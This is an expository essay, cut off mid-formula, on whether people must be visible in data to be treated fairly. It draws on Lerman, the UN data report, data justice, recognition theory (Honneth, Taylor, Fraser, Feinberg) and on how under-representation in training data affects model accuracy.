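# Visibility as a precondition for fair treatment

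## The claim that people must be visible to be treated fairly

Many writers on justice and data hold that an institution can treat people fairly only if they appear in the files, surveys, catalogues, search results and training data it relies on. The idea has advocates in law, official statistics, librarianship, computer science and philosophy. Critics answer that visibility often harms the people who are made visible.

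Jonas Lerman's *Big Data and Its Exclusions* (2013), an essay for a *Stanford Law Review* symposium on privacy, makes the case with two invented people. One is a thirty-year-old professional in Manhattan who carries a smartphone, dates through OkCupid, posts geotagged photographs, shops with loyalty cards and pays road tolls with a transponder on her windscreen. The other lives two hours away in Camden, New Jersey, which Lerman calls the poorest city in America. He works part-time in a restaurant that pays him in cash, off the books. He has no phone, computer, car or passport, goes online at the public library and pays cash on the bus.

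Lerman argued that companies and governments that use data about people to plan will plan for the woman who generates a lot of it, not the man who generates little. Shops may not open in his neighbourhood, leaving him with fewer places to shop and work. Officials who use data to allocate services may overlook his needs. Lerman called the result a "new kind of voicelessness".

Part of his case is statistical. More data does not correct the error that arises when the missing people differ from the recorded ones. Enthusiasts for big data tolerated messy records because they expected errors to cancel out in a large enough dataset, but this only works for random errors. Suppose a fifth of a city's residents leave no travel data and take ten bus trips a week each, while everyone else takes four. The true average is 5.2 trips, but the average in the data is 4. The shortfall of 1.2 is the missing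 share multiplied by the difference between the groups (0.2 × (10 − 4)). It does not depend on the number of records, so collecting more data on the same four-fifths of residents only makes the planners more confident in the wrong figure.

Still, both people are invented, and Lerman describes most of the harms as things that "may" or "could" happen. To show how many people are on the margin, he cited a United Nations agency's estimate that 39 per cent of the world's people, and 16 per cent of people in Africa, used the internet in 2013. He had no figures for what happens to people on the margin, and he expected the gap in access to shrink.

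### The argument in three premises

Behind the two portraits is a general argument, which runs roughly like this:

1. Institutions act on representations of people, such as files, samples, maps and statistical models.
2. An institution gives little or no weight to the needs of someone whom its representation omits or barely contains.
3. An institution that gives someone's needs little or no weight does not treat that person as an equal.

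It follows that an institution treats as equals only the people who appear adequately in its representations.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute for any institution that deals with thousands of strangers. Premise 2 is weaker, because a planner who knows that her ticketing data omit cash fares can add an allowance for them, and so give weight to people missing from the data. Premise 2 therefore describes what institutions tend to do when nobody corrects them. Automation can entrench this tendency. For example, the economist Catherine Tucker uses the term "algorithmic exclusion" for cases where a system returns no usable output about a person because it lacks data on them.

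Premise 3 is a moral claim that depends on what equal treatment requires. One old answer is that like cases deserve like treatment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, this principle underlies all comparative accounts of fairness, which judge how an institution treats one person by how it treats another. The principle seems to support premise 3. If the man in Camden needs a bus as much as the woman in Manhattan needs her subway, an agency that considers only her need treats like cases differently, even though nobody there decided to.

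However, the principle of treating like cases alike doesn't specify which similarities matter. In the dispute over COMPAS, a program that helps American courts predict reoffending, one side can demand that people who are equally likely to reoffend get the same score, while the other can demand that people with the same score be equally likely to reoffend. Both demands apply the principle, but an imperfect tool generally cannot meet both when two groups reoffend at different rates.

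Some complaints don't depend on how others are treated. The philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished what a person is due in relation to others from what a person is due regardless of them. If a state owes every child schooling, a child it turns away for lacking a birth certificate has a complaint even if it turns every other child away too.

### Five senses of visibility

The word "visible" covers at least five conditions in these debates, and a group can have one while lacking another.

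*Presence* means having any records in the data. Someone who has never joined a library is absent from its loan history, so a librarian who orders books by studying past loans learns nothing about her taste. Presence comes in degrees, and a group is under-represented when its share of the data is smaller than its share of the people the system serves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even a proportional sample may include too few members of a small minority for a tool to work as well for them as for everyone else.

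A *group label* is an entry for a person's sex, ethnicity, disability or other group. A clinic may keep a detailed file on a patient who uses a wheelchair but have no field for wheelchair use. Staff then cannot find out how many wheelchair users missed appointments in the month the lift was broken.

*Portrayal* is how others depict a group, accurately or not. A local newspaper that mentions a housing estate only in its crime reports gives the residents plenty of presence but a bad portrayal.

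*Exposure* is the attention users are likely to give an item based on where a system places it. A good plumber on the fifth page of search results gets few calls, even though she has a record, the right label and a fair description.

*Recognition* is the most demanding of the five, and the philosophers Axel Honneth and Nancy Fraser built theories of justice around it. A person has recognition when others treat him as someone whose claims count, which takes more than noticing or identifying him. A shop guard who follows a customer from aisle to aisle has noticed him and may even know his name, but may still think his complaint about being followed isn't worth hearing.

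Visibility is also always specific to a particular system. Lerman's restaurant worker is nearly absent from commercial data but, for all Lerman tells us, could have a thick police file.

### What "precondition" can mean

Writers who call visibility a precondition of fair treatment may be making any of three claims, and they do not always keep them apart.

On the conceptual reading, people cannot be treated fairly unless they are visible, so a single counterexample would refute the claim. If visibility means presence, the planner who makes allowance for cash-paying passengers missing from her records seems to be a counterexample. A defender could reply that her allowance is itself a crude representation of those passengers. This reply saves the claim only by broadening "representation" to cover any thought a planner has about anyone, and the argument then no longer supports a demand for more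 records. If visibility means recognition, the conceptual reading is far more plausible, but it is nearly true by definition, because treating people fairly already seems to include treating their claims as ones that count.

On the epistemic reading, a lack of visibility need not make anyone's treatment worse, but it prevents people from establishing whether that treatment is fair. Group labels matter most here. The clinic with the broken lift may have served its wheelchair users badly or perfectly well, but without a label identifying them as wheelchair users, neither the patients nor the clinic can show which.

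On the causal reading, absence from data makes worse treatment more likely, other things being equal. This reading is the closest to Lerman's and allows for exceptions. It is hard to test because poverty can cause both the absence and the bad treatment. A supermarket chain may avoid Camden because its analysts have no data on the residents, or because the residents have little money, which the chain could learn from a census table. Lerman partly conceded this when he wrote that poor people and minorities were already marginal in the marketplace and that big data could "reinforce and exacerbate existing problems". A proper test would compare people with similar incomes and addresses who leave different amounts of data.

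### Losing a good and losing standing

Worse treatment also comes in two kinds, allocative harm and representational harm. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a survey of research on harm, traces the discussion of allocative harm in machine learning to a paper presented in 2017 by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach, which contrasted the two. In a keynote reported by Gizmodo, Crawford said that an allocative harm occurs when a system "allocates or withholds a certain opportunity or resource", such as a mortgage. Allocative harms usually involve housing, jobs, social services, schooling or health care.

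Representational harm comes from the way a system portrays a group or leaves it out, whether or not anyone loses a benefit as a result. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023), a study of image tagging, attributes the harm to outputs that affect what people believe about a group and, through those beliefs, the group's standing in society. In two of its examples, one search engine returned more pictures of men than of women for "doctor", and another returned pornographic sites for "Black girls" but not for "white girls". The harm is usually called erasure when a system treats a group, or what is distinctive about it, as if it did not exist.

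*Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020) distinguishes allocative harms from representational harms by their remedy. Redistributing resources can repair an allocative harm but cannot by itself repair a representational one, which arises from social and political relations between people. The paper counts under-representation as a representational harm, which is slightly at odds with Lerman's concerns, which are mostly about shops, jobs and public services.

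Both can be right, because one fault can cause both kinds of harm. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) gives the example of a system that disproportionately misclassifies female computer scientists as teachers. This repeats a stereotype, and if a university uses the system in recruitment, the women also drop out of the hiring pipeline. The second harm does not always follow, because, as *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) observes, a human may review a system's output before a decision is made about a job or a loan. Anyone who argues that a gap in the data led to a lost opportunity therefore has to show how it did.

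### From a right not to be forgotten to data justice

Lerman doubted that existing American law could help the man in Camden. The constitutional guarantee of equal protection does not treat the poor as a protected class, and it is poorly suited to addressing disadvantages that no official intended. He turned to the antisubordination tradition in legal theory, which holds that the law should reform institutions that keep some groups in a lower status. The rival tradition, anticlassification, holds that sorting people by traits such as race is itself wrong.

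Lerman's "data antisubordination" principle would guarantee, at a minimum, that the state treats people with light data footprints equally when it provides public goods and services. Agencies that design job-training programmes or forecast housing needs might have to consider people missing from their datasets, and perhaps compensate for the omission. Courts might look more closely at decisions based on data that left out some groups. Lerman wanted the principle to apply to private companies too, to some degree. He summed it up as "a right not to be forgotten", a play on the European right to be forgotten, which lets people ask for information about themselves to be removed.

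In a footnote, Lerman rejected a duty to record everybody, which the phrase might suggest. He wrote that it would be "a strange law indeed" that compelled data users to collect everyone's information all the time in the name of equality, or to collect it from racial and economic groups in proportion to their numbers. Proportional collection would require finding out a person's race and class before gathering anything else, which he called unworkable and "a sort of double privacy intrusion".

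Lerman's remedy requires institutions to give weight to the man from Camden even if he stays missing from the data. That is possible only if premise 2 describes a habit that law can break. The footnote therefore suggests that Lerman, who wrote the best-known parable about invisibility, was not committed to the conceptual reading.

The United Nations soon put the claim more bluntly. In August 2014 it set up an expert group to advise Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon on using new sources of data for the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets that governments were due to adopt the following year. The group's slogan was "No one should be invisible," and it warned in *A World That Counts* (2014) that gaps in the data can lead to "the denial of basic rights". IISD, an institute that follows UN negotiations, dated the report to 6 November and highlighted two problems from it, a "challenge of invisibility"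 and a "challenge of inequality".

It gave figures for the gaps in the data. Nearly 230 million children under five had no birth record. Of the babies born in 2012, 57 million, or four in ten, went unregistered. Most datasets consistently left out indigenous people and slum dwellers. Officials knew the sex of only 56 per cent of the 42.9 million refugees and others in the care of the UN's refugee agency at the end of 2013. Nobody knew for certain how many disabled children were in school.

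These gaps do not all support the same claim. Schools may be shutting out disabled children, but we cannot tell from the figures. The claim about birth records is that being unrecorded itself causes exclusion. The UN group wrote that millions of people go without basic services because they are missing from official records, and Save the Children's *Why should we care about data* (2014) likewise described unregistered children as "unable to claim basic rights".

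Lacking a birth certificate can exclude a child from services because some schools and clinics require the document and turn away children without it. This exclusion depends on the requirement, so a government could end it either by registering the child or by dropping the requirement. Counts of unregistered children do not show how much of their exclusion results from the missing certificate, since a remote village may have neither a registrar nor a school.

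The UN group also warned that the more is known about people, the greater the risk that someone will use that knowledge to harm them. Its list of data rights included both "the right to be counted" and the right to privacy. It discussed balancing individual rights against collective benefits, but left the terms to later rules.

Linnet Taylor, a scholar of data ethics and law at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, made that conflict the centre of her work. She had trained in development studies and done fieldwork in Ghana. In *Global Data Justice* (Taylor, Richterich and Abend, 2019), a published interview, she recalled that mobile phones spread through poorer countries from about 2005, and researchers could suddenly track people's movements and transactions without visiting. Development scholars were enthusiastic, and Taylor cited *A World That Counts* as an example. Surveillance researchers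 had long warned that such visibility gives power to those who watch, but they mostly studied rich countries, and researchers in the two fields were not talking to each other.

Taylor thinks both sides have a point. Many people in poorer countries lack birth registration, land titles and bank accounts, and she considers better counting fundamentally important for serving them. But counting people is also surveillance, which in her experience usually becomes a means of control. She adds that people who dislike what American intelligence agencies do with their data should be wary of recommending the same treatment for the poor. She asks the whole field how to reconcile a right "to be seen and counted" with a right "to be left alone", and who gets to decide.

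Her answer is a framework she first set out in 2017 and calls data justice. It means fairness in how people become visible through the digital data they produce, and in how others then represent and treat them. The framework has three pillars.

- (In)visibility. People should have some control over whether data make them visible. They should be visible when that benefits them and is reasonable under the social contract, and not merely because a company can profit from it.
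- (Dis)engagement with technology. People should have more equal access to digital systems and also the freedom to refuse them. A school or a police force, for example, should not be able to insist on communicating through WhatsApp.
- Antidiscrimination. Data Smart Schools' *What is 'data justice'?* (2019) quotes Taylor's wording, a need "to be protected from and to challenge data-driven discrimination".

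Taylor presents the pillars as hypotheses to check against what people in different regions say they need. The brackets in the names of the first two are central to the argument, because each name pairs a claim on the system with a right to refuse it. Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero (2022), in *Data justice*, likewise read the framework as covering both a right to be seen and a right to withdraw from a database. They also describe a more political strand of data justice, which starts from the observation that the burdens of data collection fall mostly on poor and marginalised groups. This criticism leads some writers to distrust inclusion itself. *Framing data inequality as an information justice lens* (Jia, Yan and Du, 2026), based on interviews with 36 people in China, treats representation as one part of data inequality, alongside access and control.

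Taylor's own examples show why control matters. India's national identity database, Aadhaar, gives people access to welfare payments and other basic rights. Civil society groups complained that companies could demand the same records, and in 2018 the country's Supreme Court held that tying biometric data to mobile phone accounts gravely threatened privacy and liberty. A poor family may need to be in such a database to eat, but being in it also opens the family's records to companies it never chose to deal with.

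Taylor's other example is researchers who try to identify undocumented workers from their phone data. If the method worked, those workers would be visible in the data and correctly labelled as a group. But Taylor remarked that most of what happens to undocumented people after someone identifies them doesn't help them with what they say they need.

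## Recognition and the standing to make a claim

Recognition, the fifth sense of visibility, is needed before anyone is obliged to listen to a person. Finding undocumented workers through their phone data, for example, would not create that obligation. Philosophers of recognition ask how noticing a person differs from accepting that the person has a claim on you, and how someone can be noticed without having their claim accepted.

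### Honneth's invisible man

Axel Honneth (2001), in *Invisibility*, starts from the prologue of Ralph Ellison's novel *Invisible Man*. The narrator is flesh and blood, yet people look through him. He blames their inner eyes, since their physical eyes work well. The reader learns only some pages later, in passing, that he is Black and that they are white. The case is useful to Honneth because everybody in it can see, so what the narrator lacks must be whatever recognising a person adds to perceiving him.

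Honneth notes that nobles could once undress in front of their servants because, in a sense, they did not count the servants as present. The white people in Ellison's novel do something more active, since looking through a man requires showing him that you are deliberately failing to see him. Honneth grades such slights by how actively the perceiver disregards the other person. A party guest who absent-mindedly forgets to greet an acquaintance commits a mild slight. It is worse when a householder ignores the cleaner because she has no social importance, and worse still when someone makes a show of looking through a person, as Ellison describes.

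Honneth separates physical from social invisibility, because a person can be in plain view and still be socially invisible. Someone is physically invisible to me when they are outside my field of vision. To be physically visible, they must be inside it and I must identify them as a particular individual, which Honneth calls "cognising". If I mistake my cleaner for a neighbour, she isn't exactly invisible to me, but we would hesitate to call her visible. Social invisibility presupposes cognising, because I can't look through someone I haven't noticed.

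Ellison's narrator learns that he is socially invisible when others fail to react to him. He lashes out with his fists, which Honneth reads as a metaphor for any effort to make others respond. Bystanders can also observe the missing response, and for Honneth this public character is essential. Cognising a person happens privately in the perceiver's head, while recognising them is an expressive act that gives cognition, in the essay's English version, "the positive meaning of an affirmation". Merely announcing that somebody is there is not enough, since pointing at a man across a room confirms his existence but he may well take it as an insult.

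Honneth turned to the psychologist Daniel Stern's research on infants to work out what the missing gestures express. Adults smile at a baby without first forming a belief that it needs help, and the smile stands for the care that will follow. Honneth thinks greetings between adults work the same way. A nod to a fellow passenger on a train is a "meta-action", an action that signals what further behaviour the passenger may legitimately expect. By nodding, I commit to treating him considerately. Honneth explains this commitment through Kant, who described respect as the idea of a worth that checks my self-love. If I recognise someone, I give him moral authority over me and accept that he can rule out some things I would like to do.

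Honneth's connection between being seen and being owed something is easy to overstate. A gesture of recognition binds the person who makes it, but it responds to a worth the other person already had, which lies in his capacity to lead his life by reasons. People who never nod to Ellison's narrator still owe him consideration, but he has no sign that they accept this, and he reasonably expects hostility from them. People can also fake the sign. Honneth answers in a footnote that our bitterness about a false smile shows that it broke a rule we all rely on.

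### The late reversal

Honneth first treats recognition as something added to cognition, but near the end of the essay he reverses the order. He asks whether we ascribe worth to a person or perceive it, and returns to the example of an adult smiling at a baby. The smile directly expresses a perception of the baby as worthy of love, without an intervening belief, so some perception is already evaluative. Honneth sees no reason not to extend this to dealings between adults. Infants respond to what is valuable in a face before they can look at anything with detachment, and he thinks adults, too, usually notice a person's worth first. Identifying someone without recognizing their worth becomes "the exceptional case in which an original recognizing is neutralized".

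On the first picture, the white people in the novel see the narrator but withhold a gesture, while on the second, something has damaged their ability to see him. Honneth moves from babies to adults in only a sentence or two, and he admits that nobody knows how much of the adult's smile is inborn and how much is learned, so the reversal is more of a proposal than a finding.

Tarasenko-Struc's *Interpersonal Invisibility and the Recognition of Other Persons* examines the same issue through a story told by Malcolm X. The Swerlins, who ran the detention home where he lived as a boy, were kind to him, but they talked about him, and about Black people in general, as if he were "a pet canary" in the room. He concluded that they never really saw him.

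On one account of their failure, which Tarasenko-Struc calls the classification model, the Swerlins put him in the wrong category or held false beliefs about what he could understand. But suppose they knew that he understood every word and carried on because they didn't care. The classification model then implies that they saw him accurately and merely had bad motives. Tarasenko-Struc thinks his complaint would still hold, and prefers an engagement model, on which seeing someone as a person requires some concern for his perspective for its own sake. The argument rests on an intuition about one altered case, but it matters here because, if classification were enough, an accurate database would come close to recognising people just by sorting them well.

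### Equal dignity and difference

Honneth's examples are mostly face-to-face encounters. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor (not Linnet Taylor, the data justice scholar) asked what recognition requires of a whole society. In *The Politics of Recognition* (1992) he called recognition a "vital human need". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recognition*, such theorists hold that people depend on feedback from others to form an identity, and find it harder to value themselves if their society depicts them in a one-sided or negative way.

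Taylor traced a tension in modern politics to the decline of honour. Hierarchical societies honoured people as members of a rank. Modern societies replaced honour with equal respect for everyone capable of autonomy, plus esteem for individual achievement. Under a "politics of universalism", which builds on equal respect, everyone should be treated the same because of their common humanity. Under a "politics of difference", others should acknowledge what is distinctive about people, especially their culture.

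Universalism and a politics of difference can conflict over a single rule. If a law closes every shop on Sundays, it treats all shopkeepers alike, but a Jewish shopkeeper who also rests on Saturdays loses a day's trade that her Christian neighbour keeps. Defenders of difference reply that the supposedly neutral rule was already the majority's custom. Record-keepers face a similar dispute when deciding whether to ask about religion. Omitting the question is consistent with universalism, while including it provides the group labels needed for a politics of difference.

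The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons for attending to difference. One is that equal status requires it, as when the law exempts the Jewish shopkeeper so that she can compete on equal terms. The other is that her culture deserves esteem in its own right, but it is much harder to show that others owe her this esteem. Esteem given on demand by people who know nothing about the culture is arguably an added insult. Taylor's answer was to approach an unfamiliar culture as openly as possible, presuming that any tradition with a long history contains something of value. Critics also worry that public recognition of a group identity strengthens those who control the group against its dissenters.

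The first reason is enough to support the claim that visibility is a condition of fair treatment. A clinic can owe its wheelchair users a working lift even if it has no view on the worth of disability culture.

### Fraser and the circle of claimants

In the 1990s, the American philosopher Nancy Fraser worried that disputes about identity were pushing economic redistribution off the political agenda. In her *Re-framing Justice in a Globalizing World* (2005), justice means "parity of participation", which requires social arrangements that let everyone take part in social life as peers. Poverty can prevent this, and so can "institutionalized hierarchies of cultural value", which deny some people the standing to deal with others on equal terms. Fraser calls this second obstacle misrecognition and treats it as a matter of social status rather than identity.

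Fraser's definition of misrecognition changes what a critic has to prove. Honneth and Taylor tie misrecognition to damage to a person's relation to herself, which is hard to measure and presumably depends on how resilient she is. On Fraser's account, if a bank won't accept a wife's signature without her husband's, it misrecognises her even if her confidence is unshakeable. An investigator can establish this by reading the bank's rules. Honneth replied that complaints about money are also complaints about recognition, since badly paid workers feel that others undervalue what they contribute. Fraser answered that most global injustice comes from the way capitalism works, whatever people think of one another.

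By 2005 Fraser had concluded that her theory left out the question of who belongs to a political community, which has to be settled before arguments about redistribution and recognition can begin. People making those arguments had long assumed that the parties were citizens of one state. Fraser uses "misframing" for the injustice of drawing a political community's boundaries so that some people wrongly lose any chance to press claims within it. For example, a farmer ruined by currency speculators overseas can complain to his own government, but it may have no power over them, and the states that do have power don't count him among the people they answer to.

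The gravest case is exclusion from every political community. Fraser likens it to losing what Hannah Arendt called "the right to have rights". In *The Origins of Totalitarianism*, Arendt wrote that supposedly universal human rights did little for stateless people, who had no government to claim them from. Fraser calls this exclusion a kind of "political death". Its victims may still receive charity, but they become "non-persons with respect to justice".

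Fraser considers the "all-affected principle" as a better way to decide who has moral standing. It gives standing to everyone whom a social structure or institution affects. Under this principle, Jonas Lerman's cash-paying restaurant worker would have standing against the bus agency because its timetable shapes his day, whether or not he appears in its ticketing data.

### Having a claim and making one

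Fraser's remark about charity recalls Nowheresville, the world Feinberg (1970) imagined in *The Nature and Value of Rights*. People there are as kind as we care to imagine, obey the law and follow their consciences, but they have no rights. When others treat them badly, it never occurs to them to complain. A servant who doesn't get a reward he deserved feels no grievance, because his master never owed it to him.

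Feinberg illustrates what Nowheresville lacks with the example of a boy who kicks his brother. After his father punishes him, the boy is happy to apologise to his father but bitterly resents apologising to his brother, because that would admit that his brother is someone he can wrong and has to answer to.

Feinberg distinguished three uses of "claim." *Making claim to* something is an act, such as presenting an IOU, that only the right-holder or a representative can perform. *Claiming that* something is the case is an assertion anyone can make. If Smith owes Jones five dollars, a bystander can claim that the money belongs to Jones, but only Jones can claim it as his own. *Having a claim* is being in a position to do either.

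In this last definition, having a claim means being in a position to claim, and by "position" Feinberg meant having grounds. A man whom nobody will hear can therefore still have a claim, though the wording seems to blur the line between having a valid claim and being able to make it. Feinberg allowed that a person can have a claim without knowing it, or can keep quiet about it for fear that corrupt courts won't enforce it. For him, a right is a claim whose recognition is "called for" by rules or moral principles, even if that recognition never comes.

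Social invisibility therefore takes away a person's ability to make a claim that others will hear, but the claim remains valid. The state still owes schooling to a child it turned away for lacking a birth certificate. Feinberg would class the certificate as a title, like a receipt or a deed, which is evidence for a claim and not the claim itself. A lender who loses an IOU is still owed the money, though he may never collect it. If a statute granted schooling only to registered children, however, an unregistered child would have no legal claim and would have to rely on a moral one.

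The argument for visibility depends on people having claims before they become visible. If they acquired claims only by becoming visible, an institution that overlooked them would do them no wrong, and what happens to the man in Camden would not be unfair.

Losing the ability to make claims is still serious. Feinberg called a right very "imperfect" if its holder cannot even claim recognition of it. He also held that anyone with a minimally plausible case has a right to a fair hearing, even if the case fails. A benefits office that cannot register a man's complaint denies him that hearing, and so wrongs him even if he wasn't entitled to the benefit. Others can make up for part of the loss. A charity can claim that unregistered children are missing school, and a lawyer can act in their name. But an advocate can't give people the ability to "look others in the eye", which Feinberg thought comes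 from claiming.

### Visible and excluded

Honneth presents seeing someone as a person as the first step towards treating him well. Chmielewski (2025), in *Perception, Recognition, and the Aesthetics of Exclusion*, argues that it is equally a precondition of exclusion. He thinks nobles undressing in front of their servants are a poor example of social invisibility. The nobles were following custom, and few of them can have meant it as a message to the servants. They also relied on the servants' skill and understanding, which nobody expects of an object. Masters sometimes set out to humiliate servants, too, which is possible only if they see them as people.

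Chmielewski's main case is antisemitism. Before 1933, Germany had roughly half a million Jews, about three-quarters of one per cent of a population of just over 67 million. Most were thoroughly assimilated and did not stand out until Nazi propaganda and law specified in detail the features by which others were to identify them. For the regime, making Jews visible was the first stage of eliminating them. Chmielewski adds that Primo Levi and Jean Améry learned that they were Jewish only when racial laws reached Italy and Austria. Some Jews survived by hiding or blending in.

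Chmielewski explains this with the idea of a "perceptual regime", a set of socially learned rules about what to notice and how to judge it. People who exclude others may see them all too sharply, because their society has trained them to.

This example, if accepted, shows that visibility does not lead to fair treatment by itself, but the sense of visibility matters. The Nazi state recorded German Jews in its files, labelled them as a group and portrayed them viciously, but refused them recognition. Chmielewski makes the stronger claim that the regime did extend "primary recognition" to them, a bare awareness of them as persons. His evidence for this is mixed. He quotes Levi's account of an oppressor in Auschwitz whose look "was not one between two men" and seemed to come through the glass of an aquarium, which sounds more like a failure of primary recognition.

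Honneth was aware of the danger. In a footnote in *Invisibility*, he sets aside the use of visibility as an instrument of power, citing Michel Foucault's analysis of the panopticon, a prison designed so that guards can watch every inmate. He later wrote that hatred can also express elementary recognition, but that such recognition always contains some "openness, devotedness, or love". These two claims are hard to reconcile. Chmielewski accepts a repair proposed by the philosopher Heikki Ikäheimo, in which full recognition means giving another person's concerns weight regardless of one's own. A con artist lacks this kind of recognition because, although he is good at seeing the world through his victim's eyes, her concerns matter to him only as far as they help him rob her.

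If exclusion is a trained way of seeing, more information about the excluded people may not change it. In *Ways of (not) seeing*, Owen (2023) compares four philosophers on how people pass from invisibility to visibility. He compares Honneth and the French philosopher Jacques Rancière with Wittgenstein's remarks on seeing aspects, as when a drawing of a duck comes to look like a rabbit although no line has moved. Rancière uses the term "police order" for the social order that determines in advance whom others will see and hear as participants. Danielle Petherbridge, who compares Honneth and Rancière with Judith Butler, also thinks theorists have neglected the question of what makes a person recognisable in the first place.

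Owen draws on writing about racism by Frantz Fanon and others to test both accounts against Stanley Cavell's idea of "soul-blindness", a failure to see a human being as human. *Soul-Blindness, Police Orders and Black Lives Matter* (2016) argues that soul-blindness and police orders sustain each other, which would mean that changing either people's attitudes or the rules is not enough alone. Owen ultimately prefers the work of James Tully, because he thinks it deals better with struggle and "uptake", which means that others respond to a claim as a claim. Tenants who withhold rent over a broken boiler are very visible to their landlord, but if he sees only a debt to collect, their claim has had no uptake.

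Visibility is therefore not sufficient for recognition, and the case for calling it necessary is limited. I can't greet a particular man without noticing him, and a court can't hear a plaintiff it doesn't know about. But a hospital that treats everyone who comes through its doors accepts the claims of people it has never identified, and the philosopher Ian Carter argues that respect can even require us not to look too closely at people's capacities. Someone has to identify me before I can receive my own back pay or the right diagnosis, but the need is less obvious when an institution owes everybody the same thing. *'No pictures of you anywhere … You were alive'* (2024) argues that where racism persists, invisibility can protect people from ways of seeing that lead to violence.

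### Can software misrecognise anyone?

Honneth's argument doesn't transfer directly to databases. Others have identified his invisible man and disregard him anyway, whereas the planners have never noticed Lerman's restaurant worker. In Honneth's terms, the worker is physically invisible to them, but they haven't looked through him. They would be looking through him if they learned that their ticketing data omit passengers who pay cash and then carried on as before. Adding the worker to the data would not amount to recognition, since a record identifies a person without committing anyone to anything.

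*The Struggle for AI's Recognition* (Waelen and Wieczorek, 2022) applies Honneth's *The Struggle for Recognition* to gender bias in AI. Honneth describes three forms of recognition: love, which affirms a person's needs and supports self-confidence; respect for her as someone who can make her own decisions, which supports self-respect; and esteem for what she contributes to society, which supports self-esteem. Waelen and Wieczorek find that AI systems fall short on all three. Speech and face recognition that works worse for women neglects their needs as users. Fertility apps that assume every user wants a baby show little respect for women's choices. Hiring software that gives no credit for years spent raising children withholds esteem.

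Some of this stretches Honneth's theory a long way. By violations of love he meant abuse and rape, and an unreliable voice assistant is hardly comparable, even if neglect counts too, as Waelen and Wieczorek suggest. "Recognition" also has more than one meaning here. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social and Political Recognition* distinguishes identifying a friend in the street from acknowledging someone's status or rights, and a speech system that mishears a woman has failed only at something like the first. Waelen and Wieczorek connect the two by arguing that a company releasing a product that works much worse for women makes them look like less important customers, whatever the company intended.

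They also have no direct evidence that such failures damage women's self-esteem. They cite studies of Instagram and fitness trackers, and call for research on the question. Fraser's definition doesn't depend on the results, because it concerns whether poor speech recognition keeps women from taking part on the same terms as men, for example in an office where staff dictate their reports. Relational egalitarians, who hold that justice is first about how people stand towards one another and then about how much each has, would ask much the same thing. They would also want to know whether the women can complain and get an answer, which can't be determined by comparing error rates.

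Waelen and Wieczorek say they don't attribute intentions to AI. In their view, AI passes on misrecognition that already exists between people and gives it a lasting form, much as legal institutions can. They accept that a user may still feel slighted by the machine itself.

Most theories of recognition imply that this feeling, though understandable, has the wrong target. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most theorists hold that someone can recognise others only if they can understand that others are free and equal, and share with them a practice of holding one another to account. Honneth's nod matters because it commits the person who nods. When a customer-service chatbot greets a caller warmly, the greeting could commit only the company.

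Theorists disagree about whether a corporation has intentions of its own or only the combined intentions of its members. They broadly agree, however, that an institution such as a constitution can disrespect people, because it expresses and reinforces the attitudes of those who wrote it or keep it in force. Protest against institutions would otherwise make little sense. Software seems similar to a constitution in this respect. It can carry misrecognition, but the people and organisations that design and maintain it are responsible for that.

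Suppose a hospital's online booking form requires a surname, and an Indonesian patient who has only one name can't submit it. The programmer probably never thought of people like her, so there may be no contempt involved. The form still misrecognises her on Fraser's definition if it ranks some naming customs above others and keeps her from using the hospital as other patients do. On Honneth's definition, the misrecognition may begin only when she telephones and a clerk says that the computer won't allow the booking. By then somebody has identified her, heard her claim and declined to take responsibility for it.

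## What under-representation in training data does to accuracy

Engineers build speech recognisers, face-matching programs and medical prediction tools by machine learning, in which a program adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large set of examples, called the training data. The model is often less accurate for groups that rarely appear in those examples. These tools can therefore fail a group without anyone having written a rule that causes the failure, unlike a booking form programmed to reject patients with only one name.

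### One value for everyone

Training usually minimises average error, and a small group contributes little to that average. Suppose a bank has to choose a height for its only counter. Standing customers (group A) need one height, labelled 0, and wheelchair users (group B) need a lower one, labelled 1. Each customer's error is the square of the distance between the counter's height and the height they need.

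If wheelchair users make up a share p of the bank's records and the bank sets the counter at x, the average error is (1 − p)x² + p(1 − x)². The slope of this expression is 2(x − p), so the average error is smallest when x = p. Group A then has an error of p² and group B has an error of (1 − p)².

| B's share of the data (p) | Value chosen | A's error | B's error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
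| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.0475 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

When B's share is 5 per cent, its error is 361 times A's. The average error falls as wheelchair users become rarer, so a manager who looks only at the average will think the counter is getting better. When the records include no wheelchair users, the average error is zero, but the error for any wheelchair user who comes in is at its largest.

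Squaring the errors helps group B because it penalises large misses heavily. If the bank used plain distance instead, the best value would be the median customer's height, which is 0 whenever wheelchair users are in the minority. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, use a similar pair of examples and call the result "representation disparity", meaning high accuracy overall but low accuracy for a minority.

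This error can occur even when nobody is under-represented. If wheelchair users are 5 per cent of the customers and 5 per cent of the records, the data match the clientele, and B's error is still 0.9025. Doubling their share of the records would only reduce it to 0.81. The bank could set the counter at 0.5 and give everyone an error of 0.25, but the average across its real customers would then be more than five times as high. It has to decide whether to minimise the average error or the error of the worst-served group. Hashimoto and colleagues favour the worst-served group, citing the philosopher John Rawls, and acknowledge that their view is open to the standard objections to Rawls, such as that it is extremely averse to risk.

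### When the model can tell the groups apart

The bank could also build two counters. Similarly, a flexible model can learn a different answer for each group if its inputs contain some sign of which group a person belongs to. The groups then no longer have to share one answer, but the model still has to learn B's answer mostly from B's examples. The average of n noisy measurements has an expected squared error proportional to 1/n, so this error is 19 times as large for a group with 500 records as for a group with 9,500. Both errors may be tiny, though, and both shrink as records accumulate, so a group's absolute number of examples matters more here than its share.

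Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a scaling law for the cases in between. For a group g with n_g examples in a training set of n, it says roughly that

error of g ≈ σ² · n_g^(−a) + τ² · n^(−b) + δ

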